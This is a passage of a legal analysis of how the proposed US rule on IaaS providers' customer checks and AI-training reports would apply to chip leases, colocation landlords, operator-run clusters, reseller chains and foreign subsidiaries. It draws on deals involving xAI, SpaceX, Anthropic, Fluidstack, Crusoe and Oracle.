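Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) described a financing plan for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A special purpose vehicle, a company set up for one deal, would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for Colossus 2, its largest data center site, in Memphis. The trade publication Verdict reported a five-year lease, with the lenders' claim secured on the chips and not on xAI's other assets. Investing.com's *Musk's xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), which relayed a report by The Information, called the arrangement "lease-to-own" and reported that xAI wanted to own most of its data centers directly, unlike competitors that relied on cloud companies, but could not fully fund this itself.

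SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, lists three leases of "computing and related equipment" from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. An xAI subsidiary is to pay about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. The description of the leases does not name Colossus 2, but the investor, timing and size broadly fit the press reports.

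Valor owns the chips on paper, but xAI seems to control them. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that xAI's subsidiary sold the chips to Valor and leased them back, and that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, decided this was not a real sale because the subsidiary had kept effective control. Valor was therefore more like a lender with the chips as collateral. The filing confirms that SpaceX recorded some of its AI infrastructure obligations as "failed sale-leaseback transactions", but the explanation of PwC's reasoning comes from Roytburg. Bloomberg's sources had described the vehicle as buying the processors itself, but in both accounts Valor was the lessor and xAI's subsidiary was the user.

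It is less clear who maintains the machines. The filing's description of the leases does not assign that job to anyone, and there is no known public account of Valor repairing or running servers, which would be unusual work for an investment firm.

On these facts, Valor is probably not offering an IaaS product. It provides money and holds title, while xAI uses whole machines and runs its own software on them. The accounting treatment supports this reading but shouldn't decide it, because accountants were asking whether Valor had really acquired an asset, and a lease could pass that test without changing who runs the chips. The answer would change if the lease contracts required Valor to keep the machines working.

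An arrangement in the same filing gives another reason to doubt the broad reading of leases. In 2024, a municipality bought servers and networking equipment from the company and leased them back to it to reduce the company's property tax. The municipality paid with bonds of $442 million and $258 million, which it issued to the company, so the deal had no net effect on the company's accounts. If owning leased servers were enough to make someone an IaaS provider, the municipality would have been one, and the proposed rule would have required it to have a written customer identification program.

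A company that leases chips can also become a supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in May to give the AI developer Anthropic access to roughly 325,000 Nvidia chips across its Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month, and weeks later agreed to provide Google with about 110,000 for $920 million a month. SpaceX said in its filing that it meant to offer spare capacity to a limited number of outside companies and might later compete with AI cloud providers. If Anthropic and Google run their own software on the chips and SpaceX maintains the machines, SpaceX is providing the same kind of service as Tessel did when it rented servers to Larkspur, and the rule would cover it.

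Whether Valor owned some of those chips would not matter, because the definition of an IaaS product does not require the provider to own the machines. The rule could therefore exclude a leased chip while xAI trained its own models on it, but cover the same chip once SpaceX rented it to another lab. The consequences might be small when the customers are American, but a foreign lab could sign either kind of contract.

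### The lab's own servers in someone else's hall

Now suppose Larkspur buys the servers and puts them in Dunmore's colocation hall. Dunmore supplies space, power, cooling and network connections, but it does not provide processing or storage, because Larkspur gets those from its own machines. The preamble's broad sentence about access to hardware does not change this. Larkspur needs Dunmore to let its technicians into the hall, but they are there to reach Larkspur's own property, not computers that Dunmore is offering.

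The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded domain name registration because the registrar provides no computing resource. The same reason applies to Dunmore, except for the network connections.

Colocation differs from renting a server because the servers and the space have separate owners, and ownership of the servers can change without anyone moving them. An agreement involving Google and Fluidstack, a company that builds AI clusters, covers this possibility and is reproduced in the contract database Law Insider. If Google buys equipment in the tenant's space, Fluidstack must ensure that Google has four months of access to remove it, and may not treat it as abandoned in the meantime. A lab could rent a cluster, then buy the machines and be outside the definition from then on, at least if the seller only housed them after the sale.

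We found no public comment on the proposal that directly addresses colocation. Wilson Sonsini expected the rule to apply to "certain data center operators," which is not much help because some operators rent out servers and others rent out only space. i2Coalition objected that the proposed definition of a provider ignored market realities about access to customer information. This objection would be especially strong coming from a colocation landlord, which normally cannot see what its tenants' machines are doing.

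### Example 4 and the owner of the building

The draft contains one example of a building that houses someone else's computers. In Example 4 of section 7.308, on reporting AI training, Corporation A, a U.S. person, agrees to train a model for Corporation B, a foreign person. The model is of the kind that providers must report, and the computers are "co-located in a facility owned by Corporation C". The Bureau of Industry and Security concludes that this is a covered transaction and that Corporation A is responsible for reporting it.

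The natural implication is that Corporation C does not have to report. This is the only one of the four examples that names the responsible company, so the Bureau seems to have added it specifically to deal with the landlord. The omission of C is more significant because the general duty applies to "each U.S. IaaS provider" that knows of a covered transaction, and is not clearly limited to the provider's own transactions. If owning the building made C a provider, C would arguably have to report whenever it knew about the training, so the Bureau apparently did not think that owning the building was enough.

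The example is good evidence about landlords, but it does not exempt them. It leaves open whether C knows about the training, supplies the network or employs any of the technicians. It also leaves open who owns the computers, so A could be leasing them from a finance company. The example concerns only the reporting of training runs, so a landlord would have to infer that the customer checks work the same way.

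Example 4 is also an awkward guide to the definition because Corporation B asks A to do the training and may never install any software itself, so A's service does not look much like IaaS. The Bureau describes A only as a U.S. person, although the reporting duty applies to IaaS providers. The drafters may have been thinking much more about who carries out the training than about who supplies the infrastructure.

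The most important omission appears when there is no Corporation A. Suppose B, the foreign lab, buys its own servers, installs them in C's hall and trains its own model. The model, chips and hall could be the same as in Example 4, but A is not there to file the report. Commerce might want C, the only American company involved, to file it. The text gives little support for that, because C has no stated duty when A is present and no provision transfers A's duty to C when A is absent. On the better reading, the government would receive no report, though it would have received one if B had hired A to do the same work.

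If Commerce revived only the customer checks, Example 4 would probably disappear with the rest of section 7.308, whose legal basis was the revoked AI order. Landlords would then have to rely on the definition of an IaaS product alone. That should usually be enough, but the word "networks" in the definition could leave some doubt.

### When a landlord supplies the network

Dunmore provides an internet connection and the cables that link its halls. The definition lists networks among computing resources, so on a quick reading Dunmore might seem to be an IaaS provider.

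Its best answer is that the product must also be one "with which" the consumer can install and run its own software. Larkspur runs its software on its own servers, and the cable only carries the data. But the Bureau did not apply this condition strictly to content delivery, proxy services and domain name resolution. The Consumer Technology Association asked Commerce to exclude all three, partly because, it said, they do not present the threat the rules are meant to address. If Commerce kept them and read the condition as loosely for internet connections, the rule could cover Dunmore, but it would also cover every internet provider and perhaps every office landlord with shared Wi-Fi.

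The Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of affected companies is strong evidence against that result. The Bureau expected that the rule would not affect most telecommunications resellers, which buy network capacity and resell it, because they do not resell IaaS products. If a network connection were an IaaS product by itself, most of these companies would be reselling one.

The answer could differ for equipment that does more than carry data. If Dunmore supplied a small server on which Larkspur ran its own firewall software, that server would meet the definition, and Dunmore would have an IaaS customer. The 50,000 chips that Larkspur owns would still not be part of Dunmore's product.

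The case would be harder if Dunmore owned the switches that connect the chips to each other. The cluster could not train a large model without them, and they are clearly a network. Dunmore would still have a good argument as long as Larkspur's code ran only on Larkspur's servers, but a much weaker one if Larkspur could load its own software onto the switches.

### A building leased empty with power

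The network argument no longer applies if Dunmore provides only an empty building with a large electricity supply, and Larkspur installs the cooling, cables, switches and servers. The only words in the definition that could cover Dunmore are then "other fundamental computing resources". If electricity counted because computing depends on it, a floor strong enough to hold the racks would count too. The phrase also follows processing, storage and networks, which are all things that computers do. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more of the same kind, so this one probably doesn't cover a building or its electricity.

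This holds even if an outside company owns and runs equipment that the cluster depends on completely. SpaceX disclosed that its subsidiary had formed a joint venture with Solaris, an energy equipment company, to supply off-grid power to a data center campus. The venture, in which Solaris holds 50.1 percent, owns the generators and leases them to a SpaceX subsidiary, and a Solaris subsidiary manages their operation. The chips would stop without those generators, but the generators run none of the lab's software, and leasing them out is not offering an IaaS product. The rule could plausibly apply to a landlord or power supplier only if that company started providing or running the computers.

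## Clusters run by an outside operator

Hollis, which supplies the technicians for Larkspur's cluster, could do much more than make repairs. The phrase "operator-run" could describe three different contracts: Hollis could own the servers and manage them for Larkspur, Larkspur could own the servers and pay Hollis to run them, or Hollis could do the training itself and hand over a finished model.

The proposed rule covers Hollis if Hollis supplies the servers and Larkspur can run its own code on them, but probably not if Larkspur owns the servers. Training a model for someone else is the hardest case, because the rule's examples are hard to reconcile with its definitions.

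### How much of the software the operator can control

Suppose Hollis takes over Tessel's role and owns the machines as well as running them. Like Tessel, it can maintain and configure them without affecting coverage, because the definition's clause on managed products allows the provider to handle "some aspects of system configuration or maintenance". The definition still requires that Larkspur be able to run software that is "not predefined".

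| What Hollis controls | What Larkspur can still do | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs, firmware and monitoring | Install any operating system and run any code | Yes |
| The operating system it delivers, which Larkspur may replace | The same | Yes |
| The operating system and job scheduler, permanently | Submit its own training code | Probably |
| Those, plus a library of ready-made training code | Write its own model and training script | Probably, but arguable |
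| The entire training program | Upload data and choose settings | Probably not |

If Hollis delivers the servers with an operating system installed, the rule still applies as long as Larkspur may replace it. The customer only has to be "able to" run its own software, so it doesn't matter if Larkspur's engineers keep the installed system. Larkspur's rights under the contract are therefore better evidence of whether the rule applies than what its engineers usually do.

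As with Tessel's scheduled cluster, the text is less clear if only Hollis controls the operating system and the scheduler. The definition refers to software "including operating systems and applications", which could mean that the customer must be able to install both. More likely these are just examples, since drafters normally use "including" that way. Still, the managed clause covers responsibility for "some aspects" of configuration, so the more of the configuration Hollis controls, the less its service resembles what the clause describes.

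Hollis might also supply much of the training code. "Predefined" seems to be about who decides what the machine runs. It can't simply mean that someone else wrote the software, because a customer who installs an off-the-shelf operating system on a rented server is an ordinary IaaS customer. If Larkspur uses Hollis's library to write its own model and training script, it still decides what the machine runs, but it doesn't if Hollis offers one fixed training program and Larkspur only uploads data and picks a few settings.

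Larkspur could also upload a partly trained model for Hollis's fixed program to continue training. The draft defines an AI model as "a component of an information system" and does not define software, so it is unclear whether uploading a model counts as deploying software. A file of model weights is a long list of numbers that a program reads, so it looks more like data than software.

Some kinds of control probably make no difference. Hollis might scan each job and refuse a few for security reasons, but that doesn't determine in advance what Larkspur will run. The code would also still be Larkspur's if Hollis's staff started the jobs on Larkspur's instructions.

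### Running machines that the lab owns

Now suppose Larkspur buys the servers and hires Hollis to run them. Hollis installs the operating system, runs the scheduler, replaces failed chips and issues the passwords. To Larkspur's researchers, the service looks the same as it did when Hollis owned everything.

The managed clause does not cover Hollis's service, even though Hollis is responsible for configuration and maintenance. The clause describes one type of IaaS product, and any IaaS product must provide a computing resource. Hollis provides labor, while the processing comes from chips that Larkspur already owns.

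Commerce's best argument would rely on the preamble's broad sentence about customers who pay for access to hardware they do not manage or control. Larkspur doesn't manage its hardware from day to day, and its researchers can reach it only through Hollis's login system. However, Larkspur still controls the hardware as its owner. It can sell the chips, move them or replace Hollis with another contractor, and Hollis has access to them only with Larkspur's permission.

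The phrase "operated within" the United States in the definition of a U.S. IaaS product doesn't help Commerce either. It only determines whether something that already qualifies as an IaaS product is a U.S. one.

The broad reading would also cover much ordinary IT work. Many companies pay an outside firm to look after their server rooms. If administration alone counted as providing computing resources, all of those firms would need a customer identification program. The Bureau left these firms out of its estimate of affected companies, so it does not seem to have had them in mind.

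A useful test is whether Larkspur would still have a working cluster if it ended the contract. If so, and it would just need new technicians, Hollis was supplying labor, but if Larkspur would have no computers to use, Hollis was supplying computing. The draft rule doesn't contain this test, but the test fits its requirement that a product provide a resource.

The test also covers ownership that exists mainly on paper. Larkspur might hold title to the chips but give Hollis exclusive use of them until they wear out, while buying computing time from Hollis by the hour. If Larkspur stopped buying, it would own machines it had no right to use. Hollis would be an IaaS provider under that contract, despite Larkspur's title.

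Hollis could also become a provider for only part of the cluster. If it lends Larkspur some of its own servers when a training run is too large for the 50,000 chips, the rule would cover those servers but not Larkspur's own chips.

### Training a model for a foreign company

Suppose instead that Larkspur is a foreign company that gives Hollis a specification and a budget. Hollis writes the code, runs it on its own machines and delivers the trained model, and Larkspur never logs in to anything.

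Under the definition alone, Hollis isn't offering an IaaS product, because Larkspur can't run any software on the machines. The reporting examples in section 7.308 make this less certain. In Example 3, Corporation A, a U.S. person, agrees to train a model for Corporation B, a foreign person. The planned model does not meet the technical conditions for reporting. After training starts, A adjusts its procedure or learns something new about the model's capabilities, and now has reason to believe that the model will meet them. The Bureau of Industry and Security concludes that the deal then "becomes a covered transaction".

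The example goes a little further than the provision it illustrates, which refers to "a development or update in the arrangements". Discovering that a model is unexpectedly capable is not obviously a change in the arrangements, since the contract, budget and code could all stay the same. A company that trains models does suit the example, because it is well placed to notice such a capability, while a company that only rents out servers might not know about it.

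The example does not specify who owns the computers or who has to report. The reporting duty applies to "each U.S. IaaS provider", but only Example 1 uses that term. Examples 2, 3 and 4 call the American company "a U.S. person", which would include any American consultancy that trains models.

One way to reconcile the examples with the duty is to read "U.S. person" as shorthand for a U.S. person that is also an IaaS provider. Example 2 supports this reading, because its American company gives credits for using its own computing infrastructure and so looks very much like an IaaS provider, yet the Bureau calls it only a U.S. person. On this reading, the examples show which transactions are covered, and the definition determines who reports them.

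Hollis would then have to report the training if it also rented servers to other customers, because a provider must report any covered transaction it knows of, even one that isn't a server rental. If Hollis used its machines only for its own training work, it would have no duty to report. Two companies could therefore do the same job for the same foreign customer, and only one would have to report it because it also has an unrelated server rental business.

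The other way is to treat any American company that trains a model for a foreign customer as a provider, at least for reporting. Example 4 makes the company that does the training responsible for the report, and it includes no other facts about that company's business. The preamble also offers some support, because the Bureau describes it there as a violation not to report a transaction that might result in a customer "obtaining or using" a large model. A customer who receives a finished model has obtained one, even if the customer never used the provider's computers.

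Both readings are arguable, but the law better supports the shorthand reading. Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require a report when a foreign person "transacts with that United States IaaS provider", and did not mention other companies. An example is also a weak basis for extending a duty to companies that the rule itself doesn't name. But the broader reading may be closer to what the drafters wanted. Half of their examples are about companies that train models for others, which would be a strange choice if most of those companies had no duty.

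The broader reading would not necessarily extend the customer checks to Hollis, because those checks apply to Accounts for IaaS products and the four examples are only about reporting.

If Hollis rents the servers from Tessel, and Hollis and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons, Tessel probably wouldn't have to report either, even if it knew who the model was for. Tessel is clearly an IaaS provider, and covered transactions include those "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. But the rule does not apply to such a customer's account if it is "opened for use by that U.S. person", and Hollis is the one using the account.

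### In-house clusters and affiliates

The rule doesn't cover a company that runs a cluster for its own researchers, because the company isn't offering the cluster to anyone and has no "formal business relationship" with itself that could be an Account.

A company's research division wouldn't be a customer of its infrastructure division, because a customer has to contract with the provider, and two divisions of one company can't make a contract with each other. This is true even if the divisions are separate persons, which someone could argue because the draft defines an entity to include a "group, subgroup, or other organization". Internal billing doesn't change this. It also doesn't matter if some of the researchers are foreign or log in from abroad, because they are using their employer's computers and have no account of their own.

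The answer may change if the cluster and the lab belong to separate companies in the same group, because each company is then a separate person. If the infrastructure company signs a service agreement with the lab and records the charges, the arrangement fits the definition of an Account almost word for word, and the definitions contain no exception for affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security also treated group companies as separate when it explained that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider is not a U.S. IaaS provider.

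The argument against coverage is that a parent that decides which part of its group will use the computers isn't "offering" them to a subsidiary. This is fairly persuasive if there is no agreement or payment, but much less so if the companies have signed a contract, since a deal negotiated with a single customer probably counts as an offer in other cases. In Example 2, the American company is an investor in the foreign one, which suggests that ownership ties do not take a deal outside the reporting duty.

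This could have odd results for an American company with researchers in London. The draft treats a foreign branch of an American company as a U.S. person, so the rule does not apply if the researchers work for a branch and use the parent's cluster. A subsidiary organized under British law is a foreign person, so if it employs the researchers and has a contract to use the cluster, the parent might have to verify the identity of a company it owns. That check would be a formality, but a report on the subsidiary's training runs would be more informative, and the draft doesn't let the Secretary exempt anyone from reporting.

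SpaceX uses its Colossus sites for its own work and for customers. In its share filing, quoted in part by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity under "Cloud Services Agreements" that either side can end on 90 days' notice. The rule would not cover the Grok training, even if it covered Anthropic's use of the same site.

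### Anthropic's data centers with Fluidstack

It can be hard to tell from public information what an operator is supplying. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a cluster builder. Both Anthropic and Fluidstack (2025) described the sites as custom built for Anthropic, but those descriptions don't establish who owns the chips or runs them.

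Anthropic gave more detail when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that under its Anthropic Direct approach, the company leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities that others operate on its behalf. The filing names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of data center development and operations services. On this account, Fluidstack runs a site containing chips that Anthropic leases from someone else.

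Forlini (2026) describes the same filing differently in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. She reports that Anthropic's partners secure the land and power and manage the data centers, and that Anthropic leases computing from them. If so, the partners are supplying working computers, and the rule would cover that service.

The financing fits the first account better. Epoch AI identified roughly $35 billion of debt to buy TPUs, Google's AI chips, for Anthropic, and about $15.2 billion of separate loans for five Fluidstack data centers. Broadcom, a chip company, conditionally supports much of the chip debt in case Anthropic stops paying, while Google's support for the buildings applies if Fluidstack stops paying. This suggests that Anthropic rents the chips and Fluidstack rents the buildings.

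Two other reports agree that Anthropic leases the chips. Forkast describes special purpose vehicles that buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the Broadcom notes pay Anthropic's chip rent. Forlini may have been describing the same leases, since the lease in her article and Broadcom's leases all last five years. Anthropic therefore probably leases the chips directly and Fluidstack probably doesn't own them, although the public record doesn't clearly show who holds title to them at each site.

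There is less evidence about who runs the chips. ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal* covers a related project in Louisiana, where Fluidstack leases the site from the energy company Hut 8, and refers to clusters "managed by Fluidstack". Lockwood's outline of the arrangement has Fluidstack installing and operating the chips, networks and storage, but he put a question mark after that line. Forlini reports that Anthropic built its own software for deciding which work runs on which chips, so Anthropic seems to control at least some of the scheduling.

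The public record does not show who controls the operating systems, who has to replace a failed chip, who owns the network switches and storage, or whether Fluidstack promises to keep the machines working. These details matter more to whether the rule applies than the program's name or the amount of money involved.

On the most likely facts, there may be no IaaS provider in the arrangement. The companies leasing out the chips resemble Valor, xAI's lessor, and probably supply financing rather than computing. Fluidstack supplies buildings and labor. Anthropic does not own the chips, but if it replaced Fluidstack, it would presumably keep its chip leases and need only a new operator and perhaps a new building. The answer would change if Fluidstack owned storage servers on which Anthropic ran its own software, or if its contract made it responsible for delivering working computers.

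Anthropic might also operate the clusters itself. In June 2026, Florida Statesman's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report that the company planned to lease and run its own data centers. If it did, the case that an IaaS provider is involved would be even weaker.

This gap in the rule may have little practical effect for Anthropic. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so even a covered provider would have few duties toward it if all its beneficial owners were also U.S. persons. But a foreign lab could use the same structure, leasing chips from a finance company and hiring an American operator to run them in the United States. If the lab trained a large model on them, there might be no company with a duty to verify its identity or report the training.

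## Which company counts as the provider or a foreign reseller

A lab may get its cluster through a chain of companies, each renting the same machines to the next. The proposed rule can apply to two of these companies at once. If one of them is foreign, the rule may apply to it only through its contract with an American company, or not at all.

### American products and American providers

The draft defines a U.S. IaaS provider as any U.S. person that offers an IaaS product. A U.S. person is a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or "any person located in the United States". An American company's foreign branches count as part of the company.

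The test for a U.S. IaaS product is looser than the test for a U.S. provider. Under the definition the Bureau of Industry and Security took from the 2021 order, a product qualifies if a U.S. person owns it or if it operates within the United States. The provider has to be a U.S. person wherever the machines are. A cluster in Texas can therefore be a U.S. IaaS product without having a U.S. IaaS provider.

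| Who rents out the cluster | Where the machines are | Is it a U.S. IaaS product? | Is there a U.S. IaaS provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company that owns it | Texas | Yes | Yes |
| An American company that owns it | Norway | Yes, by ownership | Yes |
| A Norwegian company that owns it | Texas | Yes, by location | Only if the company counts as located in the United States |
| A Norwegian company that owns it | Norway | No | No |
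| An American company that rents it from a Norwegian owner | Norway | Probably not | Yes |

The customer checks apply to each "U.S. IaaS provider of U.S. IaaS products", so both the provider and the product must be American. The duty to report AI training refers only to the provider. On a literal reading, the American company in the last row would have to report a foreign lab's training run but would not have to verify the lab's identity. The Bureau may not have noticed this difference.

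Commerce could try to close the gap by citing the preamble, where the Bureau says it "considers Reseller Accounts as IaaS products". The American company's own account with the Norwegian owner would then be a product that a U.S. person owns. But the draft rule defines an account as a business relationship for supplying products, so calling the account itself a product is a stretch.

### Four companies and one cluster

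Suppose Dunmore leases a building to Tessel, which fills it with 50,000 chips and keeps them running. Tessel rents the whole cluster to Marlow, a cloud company, and Marlow rents it to Larkspur, a foreign lab. Dunmore, Tessel and Marlow are American and have only American owners.

| Company | What it supplies | Is it an IaaS provider? | Whose IaaS customer is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmore | The building, to Tessel | No | Nobody's |
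| Tessel | Working servers, to Marlow | Yes | Nobody's |
| Marlow | The same servers, to Larkspur | Yes, as a U.S. reseller | Tessel's |
| Larkspur | Nothing | No | Marlow's |

Dunmore has no duties under the proposed rule because it is only a landlord. Tessel's contract with Marlow is a Reseller Account, which the rule defines as an account for supplying IaaS products to someone who will then offer "those products" to a third party. Marlow is a U.S. reseller because it maintains such an account and is a U.S. person. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the preamble that U.S. resellers are providers too, so Tessel and Marlow are both U.S. IaaS providers for the same chips.

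Tessel would have to establish whether Marlow and its beneficial owners are U.S. persons, and Marlow would have to verify Larkspur. If Marlow rents out only servers it gets from others, it could adopt Tessel's customer identification program by agreement instead of writing its own.

It is less clear whether Tessel must do anything more once it knows that Marlow is American. One of the two provisions that exempt American customers refers to an account "opened for use by that U.S. person", but Marlow opened its account so that someone else could use the chips. The preamble also suggests that Tessel may have more to do. There, the Bureau says providers need not verify customers whose accounts a U.S. person opened, unless the account or part of it "is resold to a foreign person", which Larkspur is.

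The Bureau does not explain whose identity Tessel would then have to verify. Tessel already knows who Marlow is, and Larkspur is not its customer. The most workable reading is that Marlow would verify Larkspur's identity, since the preamble makes U.S. resellers responsible for verifying their own foreign customers. However, Tessel could not be sure that Commerce would agree.

Duplicate reports are more likely for AI training, because every provider that knows of a covered transaction has to report it. Marlow would have to report if it knew that Larkspur was going to train a model of the relevant kind. If Tessel also knew, and Marlow's account was not for Marlow's own use, Tessel would apparently have to send a second report about the same training run. But the wording of Order 14110 supports a single report, because it referred to a foreign person who transacts with "that" provider, and Larkspur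 transacts only with Marlow.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to giving infrastructure owners and resellers the same duties. An owner may have no reason to hold contact or payment details for a reseller's customers, and resellers guard those details because they are commercially valuable. The objection is good where a reseller has thousands of small customers, but weaker for a dedicated cluster, because Tessel may well have designed the hall for Larkspur. Even so, Tessel could know Larkspur's name but have no record of its payments or logins.

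Small changes to the contracts would change the number of providers. If Tessel only financed the chips and Marlow maintained them, Tessel would probably not be offering an IaaS product, and Marlow would be the only provider. If Marlow used the chips to run a finished application for Larkspur, Marlow would be the last IaaS customer in the chain, and nobody would have to verify Larkspur.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to confirm that companies selling finished applications are not resellers. It also asked Commerce to narrow the definition of "Reseller Account" to cover only products that a company buys for resale with the provider's express authorization. The coalition was wrong that the draft does not define "reseller," but right that it does not explain when a rented server combined with other features stops being one of "those products" and becomes a new product.

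Marlow might, for example, add its own scheduler, storage and support to Tessel's product. As long as Marlow is American, this hardly matters, because Marlow is a provider whether it resells that product or offers a new one. If Marlow were foreign, it could matter a lot, because the rule might apply to Marlow only as a reseller.

### Three campuses in Texas

*Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) describes the first link in a chain like this. Giga Energy, a developer, signed a ten-year lease with an unnamed American AI cloud provider for Project Clay, a 60-megawatt data center in Hunt County. Giga will "develop, own and operate the campus", which could mean it also runs the computers.

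Giga is probably a landlord like Dunmore, because the rent it charges seems too low to include the chips. The lease averages about $8.3 million a month. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic works out at roughly $3,850 per chip per month. At that rate, Giga's rent would pay for about 2,200 chips, far fewer than 60 megawatts could power. Giga's tenant would then be the company that has to identify whoever uses the chips.

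The roles are harder to work out at Childress, where Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, plans to build a campus of at least a gigawatt. ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing Datacenter Dynamics, reports that Lancium owns the land, will build the power infrastructure and will manage the site. ServerNews' *Crusoe обеспечит Meta 1,6 ГВт новых мощностей ЦОД* (2026), also citing Datacenter Dynamics, reports that Meta has contracted with Crusoe for 1.6 gigawatts of capacity at Childress and a site in Missouri.

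On this account, Lancium supplies land, power and site management, and nothing suggests it rents out computers. Crusoe could be either a landlord or a provider, because it builds data centers for other companies and also has its own cloud platform. Meta might be renting either buildings for its own servers or servers that Crusoe owns and maintains. A figure in gigawatts fits both arrangements because it measures electricity.

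Even if Crusoe is only a landlord, as it may be for Meta, it might have to report a foreign lab's training in one of its buildings solely because it also rents out servers elsewhere. Hollis might be in the same position when it trains models for others. Crusoe could probably avoid this by keeping its buildings and its cloud platform in separate companies. The issue does not arise with Meta, which is American.

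Crusoe's best-known project is the campus in Abilene that serves OpenAI. ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes Crusoe as a builder of data centers for companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Press accounts of Abilene generally describe Crusoe as developing the buildings, Oracle as leasing them and filling them with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI as using the chips.

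If those accounts are right, Oracle is the U.S. IaaS provider, OpenAI is its customer and Crusoe is a landlord. Oracle does the work of both Tessel and Marlow, so there is no reseller. This would be true even if a finance company held title to some of the chips, as long as Oracle had to keep them working for OpenAI. If Crusoe supplied running servers to Oracle, however, Oracle would be a reseller. The answer would also change if Oracle only leased equipment that OpenAI maintained. The reported roles are not enough to establish those contract terms.

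### A foreign company with an American site

Suppose Norrvik, a Norwegian company, owns a cluster in Texas and rents it to Larkspur. The cluster is a U.S. IaaS product because it operates in the United States. If Norrvik set up a Delaware company to own the cluster and sign the contract, that company would be a U.S. person and therefore a U.S. IaaS provider. If Norrvik signs the contract itself, whether it is a U.S. IaaS provider depends on whether the company is "located in the United States".

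A company organized abroad can arguably count as located in the United States. The proposed rule's definition lists persons located in the United States separately from entities organized under US law, and "person" includes companies. If a company could be located only where it was organized, the word "located" would add nothing for companies.

On a broad reading of the phrase, though, one office in Houston would make all of Norrvik a U.S. person. Its clusters in Norway would then also be U.S. IaaS products, because a U.S. person would own them.

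A sensible compromise would be to treat only the Texas operation as a U.S. person. The draft might allow this, since its broad definition of an entity could cover a local branch. But this works only if Norrvik has some organization in Texas. If Norrvik just owns machines there and pays Hollis to look after them, it is harder to describe Norrvik as located in the United States, and Hollis is selling labor. The cluster might then have no U.S. IaaS provider.

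The same phrase also affects who counts as a foreign customer. A Chinese lab with an office in California could argue that it is a U.S. person. That argument would rarely be enough to avoid the customer checks, because the lab's beneficial owners would also have to be U.S. persons. Beneficial owners include any individual with substantial control over the lab, and an executive who lives in Beijing is normally a foreign person.

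### Foreign subsidiaries of American providers

Tessel could also serve foreign labs through a subsidiary in Ireland. In the proposed rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed "to clarify" that a foreign subsidiary of a U.S. IaaS provider is not itself a U.S. IaaS provider, but the draft regulation does not mention subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster wrote that the Bureau "may later clarify" the point.

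In the ordinary case, the text supports the same answer without clarification. A company organized in Ireland is not organized under American law, and the draft's express inclusion of foreign branches suggests the drafters meant to exclude foreign subsidiaries.

The preamble and the regulation's text may conflict if the Irish subsidiary runs a cluster in Virginia. The subsidiary could then be a person located in the United States, which would make it a provider under the definition, but the Bureau's statement in the preamble has no exception for American sites. The regulation's text should prevail, but a company that relied on such a plain statement would have reason to complain.

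The exclusion is also limited because a subsidiary that is not a provider can still be a foreign reseller. Suppose Tessel owns a cluster in Ireland and its Irish subsidiary signs the contracts with customers. The cluster is a U.S. IaaS product because Tessel owns it, and a recorded agreement between the two companies could be an Account. If it is, the subsidiary would be a foreign reseller, since it would be a foreign person with an Account for supplying computing to others. Tessel would then have to require the subsidiary to run a customer identification program.

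The group could probably avoid this by having the subsidiary buy the chips. Commerce might argue that Tessel still owned them indirectly, but a company's property does not normally belong to its shareholders. Even if Commerce won that argument, the subsidiary would not be a reseller, because it would have no account with Tessel.

In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the customer checks but warned that requiring only American providers to report could lead AI developers, good and bad, to use unrelated foreign providers outside the Bureau's jurisdiction. They recommended delaying the AI reporting until allied countries had agreed to complementary rules. A developer might also avoid the reporting by switching to a foreign subsidiary of its American supplier, if that subsidiary had its own chips.

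### A foreign company that rents and re-lets

Suppose Norrvik rents Tessel's Texas cluster and rents all of it out to Larkspur. If Norrvik has no presence in the United States, it is a foreign reseller, which the draft defines as a foreign person that has set up an IaaS account to supply IaaS products to a third party. One third party is enough, and the draft covers resale "in whole or in part". Norrvik would still be a foreign reseller if the cluster were in Norway, because Tessel would still own it.

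A second foreign company, here called Skarn, could still hide the lab. If Norrvik rented the cluster on to Skarn, and Skarn supplied it to Larkspur, Norrvik would have to verify Skarn as its customer, but it is doubtful that anyone would have to verify Larkspur. In the preamble, the Bureau describes a foreign reseller as having an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider", and Skarn's account is with Norrvik. The regulatory definition omits those words, so Commerce could argue that Skarn is a foreign reseller too. But Tessel's duty covers the foreign resellers it allows to resell its products, and Tessel may never have heard of Skarn.

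### What Tessel must require of Norrvik

Arnold & Porter (2024) wrote that the proposed rule does not directly regulate foreign resellers, while Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* lists them alongside providers as companies that must develop verification procedures. The rule's text partly supports both readings. Foreign resellers "must obtain" identifying information, but the American provider must ensure that they do and must stop dealing with any reseller that fails. In practice, Norrvik's duties would probably come from its contract with Tessel.

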